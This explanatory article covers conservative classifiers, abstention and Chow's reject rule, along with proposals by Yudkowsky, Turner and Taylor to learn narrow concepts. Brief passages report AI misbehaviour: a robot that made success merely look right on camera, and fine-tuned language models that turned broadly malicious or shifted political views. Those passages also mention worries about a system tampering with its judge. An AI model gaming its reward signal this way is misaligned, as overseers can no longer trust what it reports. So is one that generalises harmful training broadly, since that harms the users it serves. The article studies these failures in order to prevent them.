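# Trading training accuracy for narrower generalization in safety-critical learning

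## Training errors, abstention and how far a model extends its labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "finding" or "no finding", or loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". Engineers build one by fitting a rule to examples that people have already labelled, and they usually judge the rule by how many labels it gets right. In safety-critical uses, it also matters how far the rule extends its labels to cases unlike the examples. Designers can limit this by accepting some errors on the training examples or by letting the system leave some cases undecided. Both choices have drawbacks, and whether they reduce harm depends on how the system's mistakes affect people and what happens to the undecided cases.

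### How a rule gets beyond its examples

A labelled example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer for it. Training searches a large family of candidate rules, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's numerical weights, for one that makes few mistakes on the examples. Training error is the share of training examples that the finished rule still gets wrong. A rule could reach a low training error by memorizing, so developers hold back some labelled examples and test the rule on those. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) liken a good result on this test to a contract that covers only average performance on future inputs from the same source as the training data. Extrapolation means applying the rule to inputs unlike the training examples, and distribution shift is a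 difference between the training cases and the cases in use.

Training examples don't determine how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs, because many rules fit the same examples. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the rules "has the shape of a cow" and "has a green background" score equally well. They give different answers only when a cow appears somewhere else. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT EECS, the university department where some of this research took place, describes a classifier that labels a cow on a beach as an orca because of the background. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many rules with equally good test scores. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no grounds for choosing among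 them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure of underspecification based on how many ways there are to fit the data and still get different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Image classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy can still disagree on many images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were about 76% accurate on the usual test images, with a spread of a tenth of a percentage point. Yet any two of them gave different answers on 16% of those images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Some of that gap comes from the choice of objects, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the usual test images when the comparison included only object types found in both collections. The copies were also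 right on only about a quarter of ObjectNet, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. But disagreement also rose for a stronger model pretrained on far more images, from 9% to 25% on matched object types.

The same team ran a medical version with ten models that graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Again, the models differed only in the random start of the last training stage. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' scores varied more than on the standard test, and the smaller sample could not easily explain the difference. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard test to pick the right model from the ten.

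The model that is most accurate on familiar data can be less accurate than others on some unfamiliar data, even though across many benchmarks models that do better on the first also do better on average on the second. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the original hospital systems and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images it was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the original systems tended to be less accurate on the subset. The researchers found the subset with an algorithm that selects images to make the correlation as low as possible, so this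 is a worst case and not what a random sample would show. It is not an artefact of the search, because they selected the images using some models and confirmed the pattern on others. The size of such subsets varied a great deal between datasets. For a set of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest was 6% of the images.

Clinical evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI approved for clinical use or already in it. When patients came from the country or city where developers had built the system, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. For patients from elsewhere, the figures were 74.1% and 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups of patients come from different studies of different systems,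 so harder diseases could explain the AI's drop in accuracy. But clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, which counts against that explanation.

A recent experiment suggests that a language model can learn a broad rule from narrow training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 additional training on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers then moved rightward on criminal justice, the environment and other topics that the examples did not cover. When asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", it gave extreme answers 28% of the time, whereas it had given none before the extra training. Its score on a test of school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the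 shift. Graham and colleagues interpret the shift as the model picking up a political identity that the examples implied. They also found the shift when they measured it with multiple-choice questions instead of an AI judge, and mixing in generic training examples did not remove it.

### Counting what a narrower rule costs

A system's accepted region is the set of inputs on which it acts or gives the label that triggers action. A conservative boundary keeps that region closer to the known examples than accuracy on those examples requires. A system abstains, or "rejects" in many papers, when it gives no prediction and leaves the case to something else, called the fallback.

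Suppose a system receives 200 applications and approves 100 of them, 90 correctly. Its operators then raise the threshold for approval, and it approves 50, 49 of them correctly.

| Term | Meaning | Original bar | Stricter bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A case wrongly placed in the class that triggers action | 10 | 1 |
| False negative | A case of that class wrongly left out | (starting point) | 41 more, if non-approval means refusal |
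| Precision | Share of positive calls that are correct | 90% | 98% |
| Coverage | Share of cases that get a prediction | 50% | 25% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among cases that get a prediction | 10% | 2% |

Precision rises from 90% to 98%, and 41 correct approvals disappear along with nine wrong ones. So the operators pay about four and a half good approvals for each bad one they avoid. That is a bargain if a bad approval lets a dangerous drug through and a poor deal if it costs the price of a parking permit. (Chow worked out the general rule for when to abstain in 1970.)

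The last two rows of the table assume that approvals are the system's only predictions and that a clerk decides everything else. If the system instead refuses everyone it does not approve, it makes a prediction in every case, so coverage is 100% under both bars, selective risk is the overall error rate, and the 41 lost approvals become false negatives. The two arrangements may use identical software and differ only in what happens to the people it does not approve.

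Formally, as Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, set it out, a selective classifier has two parts: a predictor $f$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the system commits to its prediction and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average value of $g$ over all cases, $\phi = E[g(X)]$. Selective risk is the average loss $\ell$ (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, in the simplest version) over the cases where the system commits:

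$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

Usually $g$ compares a prediction's confidence score with a confidence threshold, and the system acts on the prediction only if the score reaches that threshold. Each choice of threshold gives one point on a curve of risk against coverage.

Selective risk excludes cases below the threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a prediction that the system accepted. A program that correctly answers one easy case in a thousand and rejects the rest has a selective risk of zero but is useless. A low selective risk therefore means little without the coverage, and neither figure measures how well the fallback performed. Jürgens and colleagues identify molecules from their mass spectra, and in their work a rejected answer can go to an expert as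 a low-confidence candidate, but not every setting has an expert available.

### Three ways to be narrow

Designers can build narrowness into the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. This quantity ordinarily measures errors, but designers can add a penalty for the size of the region the model accepts. Suppose a machine has 100 examples of safe operating conditions, 97 of them close together and three far away. A region that includes all 100 also includes a lot of space between them that has no examples, where nobody knows what is safe. With a heavy enough penalty, training produces a tight boundary around the 97 and gets the other three wrong, a 3% training error that the designers accept on purpose. Proposals that AI systems should learn deliberately narrow concepts are examples of this approach.

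Raising the confidence threshold after training is much simpler, because the rule stays the same and the system just acts on fewer of its outputs. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes one form of this, coverage calibration, which sets the share of cases that must get an answer and then finds the threshold that delivers it. The method works only if confidence is lower where the rule is wrong, and distribution shift can break that link. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite imagery models on increasingly degraded inputs. On clean images, the models' confidence tracked their correctness. As the degradation increased, the benefit of discarding the least confident tenth of predictions shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models discarding them lowered accuracy, because the errors were made with high confidence and stayed above the threshold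 with the correct answers.

A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs avoids relying on the classifier's confidence. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the classes overlap there. Novelty rejection is for inputs too different from the training examples. A detector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier handles novelty, and engineers can add one to any existing model without retraining it. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a detector has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

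Rejecting inputs by their distance from the training data can work much worse than rejecting them by the model's confidence. Jürgens and colleagues compared ways of deciding which molecular identifications to reject, on a scale where 0 is perfect rejection and 1 is random rejection. When only the top-ranked molecule counted, two distance measures scored 0.98 and 0.99, while the model's plain confidence scored 0.37. Distance can be a poor guide to error because some inputs far from the training data are easy and some close to it are hard. Confidence remained useful here even though the test molecules differed structurally from the training molecules, whereas it failed under the shift in the satellite images. Neither result justifies a general preference, so a developer has to test the rejection method on the shift that the system will meet in use.

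Only the penalized training objective strictly gives up training accuracy. A higher threshold or a separate detector reduces coverage without changing the classifier's answers on the training examples. Some designs are harder to classify. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a neural network with a built-in reject option and aims for the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. Selective risk excludes errors on rejected examples, so a predictor trained only to minimize it may get worse on them. Whether this counts as lost accuracy or lost coverage depends on whether anyone uses the predictions for those examples.

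### Conservative about what?

Raising a threshold makes one particular action rarer, so it is conservative only if that action is the harmful one. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) names credit scoring and access to public benefits among the settings where no prediction may be better than a poor or harmful one. A loan system that withholds approval protects the lender from bad debts while the applicant waits or goes without, but when an alarm system withholds an alarm, nobody comes to help. People on different sides of a decision may also disagree about which action is harmful, since wrongly refusing a benefit saves the agency money but may be a disaster for the family.

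An alarm can miss real cases and also raise too many alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a test at a large academic hospital found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Raising the alert threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more patients, and lowering it would have done the reverse. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with sepsis from those without, so it separated them too poorly for a different threshold to fix both problems.

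Judging such a system requires knowing what its designers gave up in training accuracy or coverage, what they gained in return, what the fallback was (a doctor, a second test, or no action), and whether anyone measured harm. Harm often goes unmeasured. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of medical AI, found a randomized evaluation in only 16 (5.8%) of the records it charted, and notes that many randomized trials in the field measure surrogate outcomes instead of the ones that matter to patients.

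Narrow systems make the measurement even harder, because the cases they leave alone tend to have no recorded outcome. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) address this problem, called selective labels, together with distribution shift. Their method estimates how a model will perform in a new setting when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that those past decisions depended on information in the records, which would be false if a doctor acted on an unrecorded hunch.

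## A proposal to learn narrow concepts: the burrito and the screwdriver

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early case for building narrowness into what an AI system learns. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he defined a conservative concept as a rule that is relatively simple and labels as few things as possible as positive. He had in mind future systems, far more capable than any at the time, that would carry out limited tasks for their users. Such a system would search for something that satisfies a learned rule and then make it, so it could build any strange thing that the rule wrongly accepts.

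### Simple and small

*Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky's longer article on the idea, appeared on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. It begins with an example in which someone labels the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 "yes" and 4, 14 and 28 "no". At least four rules fit all seven labels.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | How many of those are new |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit | No limit |
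| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 |

A learner that looks only for simplicity will choose "all odd numbers", which accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, while one that looks only for the smallest set will choose the bare list, which is useless for any new case. Yudkowsky wanted something like the two rules in between. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's list of problems, asked whether the bare list is more complex than the rule about primes. A learner that doesn't already have the concept of a prime must define it, which is hardly worth the effort for four numbers. So which rule is simpler depends on the concepts the learner starts with.

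In the burrito problem, developers show an AI five burritos and five other things and ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may accept a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, because none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito. If the developers add one labeled "no", the new rule might still accept a burrito containing ricin, and a rule that excludes both poisons might accept one containing radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that a narrow rule would spare the developers from thinking of every poison, because the five good burritos contain none of them. The rule must still accept burritos that aren't molecularly identical to the first five.

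The boundary also has to enclose burritos themselves, not pictures of burritos, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look the same on camera. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a real example that he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team taught a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to achieve what it recognized as success. The robot placed the block where it only appeared on camera to be in the slot. Christiano believed the team solved this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. A tight boundary around the successful camera images would probably not have helped, because the misleading image resembled them.

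### Why an ordinary classifier won't make a good screwdriver

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in terms closer to existing machine learning. A system examines detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. If its concept of a screwdriver is as simple as possible, an extremely tiny one may qualify, and may also be the cheapest to produce. If the concept is as narrow as possible, it covers only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system then can't make anything that qualifies, because it can't copy any of them as precisely as they were scanned.

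The obvious method is to train a classifier and have the system make whatever object the classifier scores highest. But the non-screwdrivers in the classifier's training set are ordinary objects, and searching for a high score leads to objects unlike any it was trained on. Image classifiers are known to fail on such inputs, which are called adversarial examples when someone has constructed them to cause errors. Developers can label some of these objects and retrain, but Taylor and colleagues noted that people may not know how to label them and that the retrained network will usually have more adversarial examples.

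Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. By default it also finds a simple boundary between good and bad outcomes, so a system that pursues the inferred goal as hard as it can will tend towards the same strange cases.

Generative adversarial training uses one network to make objects and another to tell them from real examples. This favours typical screwdrivers, but telling objects apart can be much easier than making them. For instance, if the system can't obtain the exact shades of paint on the training examples, the second network can reject every screwdriver the first one makes by its colour.

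Taylor and colleagues suggested reducing each object to its important features and generating new objects that match the examples only on those features. One could do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. But they warned that the autoencoder might have adversarial examples of its own, meaning strange objects that compress to the same numbers as a screwdriver. They hoped anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, would catch some of these.

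### Charging for space

Alex Turner's *Open-Category Classification* (2018) turned the idea into a quantity that training could minimize. Turner, then a doctoral student, wanted classifiers to answer "unknown" when an input is far from the training data. An ordinary classifier of cats and dogs divides all possible images between its two labels, including the vast majority that show neither animal. Turner wanted nearly all of that space to go to "unknown", so he added a charge for the part that doesn't:

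$$\text{total loss} = L(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda_1 \hat{V}(f_\theta) + \lambda_2 R(\theta)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a classifier with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is its prediction error on an example $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The term $\hat{V}$ penalizes the share of all possible inputs to which the classifier gives a known label, and $R$ penalizes complexity. The two $\lambda$s determine how much each penalty counts. Turner applied a function to the share because the share alone would be too small to affect the total.

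The two penalties work against each other. The complexity penalty discourages drawing a contorted boundary around each example, which would be much like the bare list of numbers, while the volume penalty discourages returning to something as broad as "all odd numbers". The terms also have to be added. A comment under the post considered multiplying the prediction error by the volume, but noted that a classifier that answered "unknown" to everything would then have zero volume and therefore zero loss, whatever its errors.

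Yudkowsky had asked for the smallest simple rule that still labels the training data correctly. Turner dropped the requirement that the labels be correct. He remarked that the classifier may misclassify a small amount of data to avoid generalizing too far, and that more examples like the misclassified ones would eventually force it to expand its boundary to include them.

### When two strays are worth giving up

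Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 0 to 100, and engineers have 100 records of settings at which it ran safely. Ninety-eight lie between 40 and 60, and two lie at 90. Training must choose a single unbroken interval to label "safe". The loss is the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the share of the dial that the interval covers. Requiring a single interval is a crude substitute for the complexity penalty. Without it, training could add a sliver around 90 to include the other two records while barely increasing the share of the dial covered.

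The narrow interval, from 40 to 60, covers a fifth of the dial and gets two of the 100 records wrong, so it costs $0.02 + 0.2\lambda$. The wide interval, from 40 to 90, gets nothing wrong and costs $0.5\lambda$. The narrow one is cheaper when

$$0.02 + 0.2\lambda < 0.5\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 0.067.$$

If 90 of the records lie between 40 and 60 and ten lie at 90, the narrow interval has a loss of $0.10 + 0.2\lambda$, which is lower than the wide interval's only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.33. In this example, $\lambda$ is the number of records each unit of the dial must contain, on average, to be worth covering. The 30 units from 60 to 90 contain ten records here and two in the other case.

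With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, the rule leaves out the two strays, because the narrow interval has a loss of 0.04 and the wide one 0.05. With ten strays, the narrow interval's loss rises to 0.12 while the wide one's stays at 0.05, so the boundary moves out to 90. The rule switches to the wide interval at the fourth stray in 100 records. A very large $\lambda$ makes the rule useless. Labelling the whole dial "unknown" has a loss of exactly 1, and with two strays this is lower than the narrow interval's loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.9.

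In this calculation, the boundary depends on the share of strays, not their number. Turner's objective is an expected loss, which is an average, so 2,000 strays in 100,000 records would have the same effect as two in 100. Yet 2,000 safe runs at a setting of 90 are good evidence that 90 is safe. Summing the errors instead of averaging them would solve this, but the volume penalty would then matter less as the records accumulated.

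The loss also treats two mistaken records the same way as two rare but genuine ones. For a dial, excluding genuine records means losing some flexibility. If the records were patients, a hospital would leave out the same small group each time, and the consequences would depend on who saw those patients instead. Turner hoped that a system with a good sense of the unknown would ask people for clarification, but his proposal covers only the classifier.

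### Measuring the accepted region

Applying the penalty requires measuring how much of the input space the classifier accepts, which is easy for a dial but very hard for photographs. The number of possible 256-by-256-pixel colour images has more than 470,000 digits. Turner didn't expect random sampling to help much, because almost all random images look like static and would show only whether a class extends without limit in some direction.

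Decision trees avoid the difficulty. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some value. Suppose the input is one grey pixel with 256 possible values, and a tree answers "dog" for values from 200 upward and "unknown" otherwise. It gives a known label to 56 of the 256 values, or 22%, which can be calculated without running the tree on any input. For a larger tree, a program can add up the number of inputs that reach each "unknown" answer, so the work grows with the size of the tree rather than the number of possible inputs.

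For neural networks, Turner preferred to use the compressed space of an autoencoder. The classifier's input would be only the short list of numbers that the autoencoder makes from each image, and the penalty would apply to the volume the classifier accepts in that space. He proposed probing inward from outside until the classifier gives a known label, and repeating this from every side. The probes would find only the outer surface of the region, but in many dimensions nearly all the volume is close to the surface. In a 50-dimensional ball, for example, 99.5% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius.

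*Open-Category Classification* concedes that the number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten positions along each axis, a 20-dimensional space would need about $10^{19}$ probes from each side. The method also requires an autoencoder that leaves enough room for unfamiliar images and doesn't place them among the cats. Taylor and colleagues had pointed out this same weakness two years earlier.

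Later research has made the measurement more systematic, but it still takes a lot of computation. *PREMAP* (2024) divides the input space into pieces and encloses or fills the relevant part of each with a flat-sided shape, continuing until the total volume reaches a chosen target or it runs out of steps. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that the exact problem is #P-hard, which means that no efficient method for solving it is known. The number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case, and approximate methods can also become too slow on larger problems. Training with Turner's penalty would require repeating such an estimate, or a rougher one, as the weights change.

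### Only a penalty on false positives?

Readers of the Arbital article asked whether a conservative concept is anything more than a simple classifier heavily penalized for false positives. One of them wrote out a loss that weights the false positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false negative rate and adds a penalty for complexity. The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out the difficult part. Training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, and the system then lacks the information to work out what people meant, so it does best to stay very close to the examples they approved.

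The number example supports this reply. A false-positive penalty affects the boundary only where someone has labelled a negative example. "All odd numbers" makes no false positives on 4, 14 and 28, so multiplying the penalty by 100 leaves its loss unchanged, whereas the volume penalty increases it. The dial has no unsafe records, so a rule that accepts every setting has no false positives either.

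But developers can invent negative examples. If they scatter these evenly over the whole dial, the false positive rate on them equals the share of the dial that the rule accepts, and the two penalties become the same. *One Class Splitting Criteria for Random Forests* (2016) describes an earlier method that assumes outliers are evenly distributed in this way. So the sceptics were largely right about the form of the penalty. Turner added an assumption about where the unseen negatives are, and the merits of his penalty depend on whether that assumption is reasonable. The same reader predicted that machine learning researchers would see any remaining difference as ambiguity detection or "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know".

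### Evenly spread over what?

The volume of a region depends on how the engineers describe the inputs. Suppose they record the same dial settings on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100. The interval from 40 to 60 then covers 8.8% of the scale and the interval from 40 to 90 covers 17.6%, so the two strays are worth giving up only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.23. With the same machine and records, training at $\lambda = 0.1$ would exclude the setting of 90 on the ordinary scale but accept it on the logarithmic one.

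With images, the choice of space is much wider, since each autoencoder produces a different one. Turner recognized that a compressed space adds its own assumptions, but he defended using it because the penalty is about the classifier's behaviour and the classifier works in that space. That would make the measurement meaningful for one particular system, but it does not show that a small region in that space contains few dangerous images.

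Jessica Taylor's *Conservative Classifiers* (2016) has a way to avoid volume altogether. Taylor, the lead author of the screwdriver paper, compared how likely an input is in the training data, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, with how likely the system expects it to be in use, $p_{\text{test}}(x)$. The system uses its classifier on the input with probability

$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\ d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}$$

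and otherwise asks a person. Suppose some kind of case makes up 1% of the training data but 10% of what the system expects to meet. With $d = 2$, the classifier handles a fifth of those cases and a person handles the rest. If using the classifier costs at most 1 on average over the training data, then using it under this rule costs at most $d$ on average, even in the worst case. Changing the scale alters both probabilities in the same proportion, so the ratio and the decision stay as they were.

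The rule needs an accurate forecast of future cases, which Taylor acknowledged as a limitation. She also disliked that it sometimes uses the classifier even on points that are very rare in training. If every record includes a date, every new case is dated later than all the training cases, so the system would reject almost everything. Someone has to decide that dates don't matter, which is again a choice about how to describe the inputs.

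Taylor and colleagues doubted whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a unified category instead of a loose collection of intuitions. They considered defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. In the number example, the first three rules in the table all accept 7, 11 and 17 along with the four labelled numbers. But if the bare list also counts as a plausible rule, the rules agree only on the four labelled numbers, and the concept is useless again. The definition therefore depends on which rules count as plausible. An engineer who knows roughly how bad each kind of error is can still pick a sensible $\lambda$ for a particular machine. The doubt is more serious for Yudkowsky's purpose, because a very capable AI would need a notion of narrowness that works for tasks nobody has prepared it for.

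### Ask a judge instead

Christiano (2016) thought the burrito problem confused two tasks. One is to generalize from a few burritos to what people mean by the word, and he felt hopeless about that. The other is to predict the verdict of a burrito judge, which is a process that the developers can run. He argued that the second task requires no special work on conservatism. If a system earns its reward from the judge's approval, and "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, then making things that are definitely burritos is a good way to earn reward, and ordinary training should find that strategy.

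Yudkowsky replied that careful generalization from samples seemed much simpler to him than a judge that could detect every possible poison. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the AI could not tamper with and that would recognize poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge's practicality depends on how powerful it has to be. If it needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, developers could judge 1% of the burritos and use 50 times the maker's resources on each, which would increase the total resources used by only half. He thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough but wasn't certain, and he called the search for a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem in his approach.

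Christiano's argument is strong where a reliable judge exists and a single mistake is tolerable, because the judge supplies the negative examples that the training data lacks. It is weaker where one mistake can be fatal. If the judge sees a random 1% of burritos, the first poisoned burrito the system makes has a 99% chance of being served. A narrow concept is meant to make that first mistake less likely. Christiano also thought that a conservative system would be at a significant disadvantage against one without such limits, so anyone who adopts it has to accept worse performance.

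### Searching inside the boundary

A narrow boundary reduces the number of things a system may make, but it doesn't determine which of them the system will choose. Suppose one in a million of the accepted burritos is poisonous. A system that picks at random will almost never make a poisonous one. But if the poisonous burrito is also the cheapest, a system that looks for the cheapest accepted burrito will make it every time. The Arbital article raises this worry about its own proposal, noting that a strong enough optimizer might find dangerous cases even within a simple and conservative concept.

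Yudkowsky offered two partial remedies. First, the system could ask the user about unusual items or steps in a plan before it acts. He would count buying ingredients and cooking them as ordinary, but not building a burrito with nanotechnology. But users can approve things they don't understand. The second remedy is to count an item as unusual if it is the only accepted one with some special property that the search was looking for. That might catch the poisonous burrito that is also the cheapest. Yudkowsky saw a puzzle in this, though, because anything the AI plans is already special in having been planned by the AI.

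This worry applies much less to a system that only sorts the cases people bring to it, such as a program that screens X-rays, because the system doesn't create those cases. The worry applies again when someone else does the searching, as when spammers rewrite a message until the filter accepts it.

### Tests since 2018

Nobody appears to have published a test of Turner's loss, not even the small experiment he suggested. It would compare a classifier trained with the volume penalty to one trained without it, using an input space small enough to count every possible input. Similar objectives have a longer history. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) balanced training error against "open space risk", the share of the accepted region that lies far from any known example. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) applies such an objective to collections of decision trees.

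The best recent evidence on whether a penalty can keep learning narrow comes from fine-tuning language models, the kind of extra training that moved GPT-4.1's answers to the right on topics outside economics. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies models that become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on examples of one kind of harmful answer. A model can learn to give only that kind of harmful answer, but becoming broadly malicious is a measurably more stable and efficient solution. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a learner will by default find a rule that covers too much.

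Training a model to learn only the narrow behaviour required an extra penalty. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same team's informal account of the work, describes training models to give bad medical advice while penalizing changes to their answers in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not show the malicious behaviour on general questions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a penalty on changes under one reference prompt, a fixed text placed before the user's question. In tests with two models and two tasks, the penalty kept the new behaviour to the prompt used in training, whereas without it the behaviour spread to many other prompts.

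*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) is less encouraging. When developers fine-tune all of a model's weights, how much the model learns in the training domain largely predicts how much the behaviour spreads to another domain. This relationship was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Regularization, a general term for penalties that restrain training, generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing the learning the developers wanted, but fine-tuning only the later layers of the network could.

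These findings may be compatible, because the narrow medical models came from training small add-on components, while the discouraging result concerns training the full model. It may also matter whether a penalty limits change everywhere or only in contexts where developers want to keep the old behaviour. The second kind of penalty needs no estimate of volume, but developers must choose the contexts, which brings back some of the work of listing poisons. The result with the reference prompt suggests that a few contexts can be enough, since preserving behaviour under one prompt also limited the change under others.

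## Declining doubtful cases: Chow's rule and the price of a rejection

Turner's volume penalty changes what a classifier learns, but an older method leaves the classifier as it is and declines the cases the classifier will probably get wrong. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, where worn print and electrical noise can make a letter hard to identify. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats reading as a problem of minimizing expected loss, given a table of the loss from each kind of decision. Chow published the best-known account of the method in 1970.

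### When a guess costs more than a rejection

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. A machine reads a smudged character, and its most probable reading is "8", with probability $p$. If the machine answers "8", it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of answering is $1-p$. Rejecting the character costs $d$ for certain. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

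$$1 - p > d, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - d.$$

With $d = 0.1$, the machine should reject any character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. The total loss is a sum over characters, and the rule minimizes the expected loss on each one, so no other rule based on the same probabilities has a lower expected total loss.

When the penalty $d$ for a rejection is high enough, rejecting never lowers the expected loss. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the limit is $d = 0.5$. With ten digit classes, it is 0.9.

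The version of Chow's rule in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also accounts for the cost or benefit of a correct answer. If a correct answer costs $k$, an error costs $e$ and a rejection costs $d$, the machine should reject when the chance of error exceeds $(d-k)/(e-k)$. When a correct answer is very valuable, $k$ is a large negative number and this ratio is close to 1, so the machine should almost always guess.

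The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a rejection costs 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. But if the estimate is 0.82 and the true probability is 0.78, the rule accepts a case it should reject.

### The error-reject curve

Lowering $d$ makes a machine reject more characters and make fewer errors. Suppose it reads 1,000 characters, which fall into four groups.

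| Characters | Chance that the top reading is wrong | Errors if the machine answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 60 | 20% | 12 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 700 | 1% | 7 |

If the machine answers everything, it makes 49 errors. Rejecting the 40 most doubtful characters prevents 20 of them, or one for every two rejections. The next 60 rejections prevent one error for every five, and the next 200 only one for every 20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's analysis.

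The slope of this curve has a simple meaning. At any threshold, the next cases to be rejected are the ones whose chance of error is just $d$, so each extra rejection prevents $d$ errors on average. Adding up these small changes gives the error rate $E$ from the rejection rate $R$:

$$E(d) = -\int_0^d t \, dR(t)$$

The minus sign appears because the rejection rate falls as the threshold $t$ rises. At $d = 0.1$, the machine answers the groups with 1% and 5% chances of error, so it makes $7 + 10 = 17$ errors. Engineers can use this formula to estimate the error rate without labels, by counting how many cases the machine would reject at each threshold, but only if the machine's probabilities are right.

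With each rejection counted as 0.1 of an error, the total loss is 27, from 17 errors and 100 rejections. Answering everything would give a loss of 49, and rejecting the 200 characters in the third group as well would give 37.

Chow's curve shows errors as a share of all characters, here 1.7%. Selective risk is the same 17 errors divided by the 900 characters the machine answered, or 1.9%.

Drawing the curve for a real system needs only a ranking of its answers. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared character-recognition systems, the testers used a file of confidences to decide the order in which to reject each system's answers. One file gave them the whole curve, whereas a list of rejected characters gave only a single point.

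### When one kind of error is worse

Suppose a monitor on a production line estimates the probability $p$ that a machine has a fault. Stopping the line for no reason costs 100, missing a fault costs 5, and having a technician inspect the machine costs 1. The expected costs are then:

- $100(1-p)$ for stopping the line
- $5p$ for carrying on
- $1$ for an inspection

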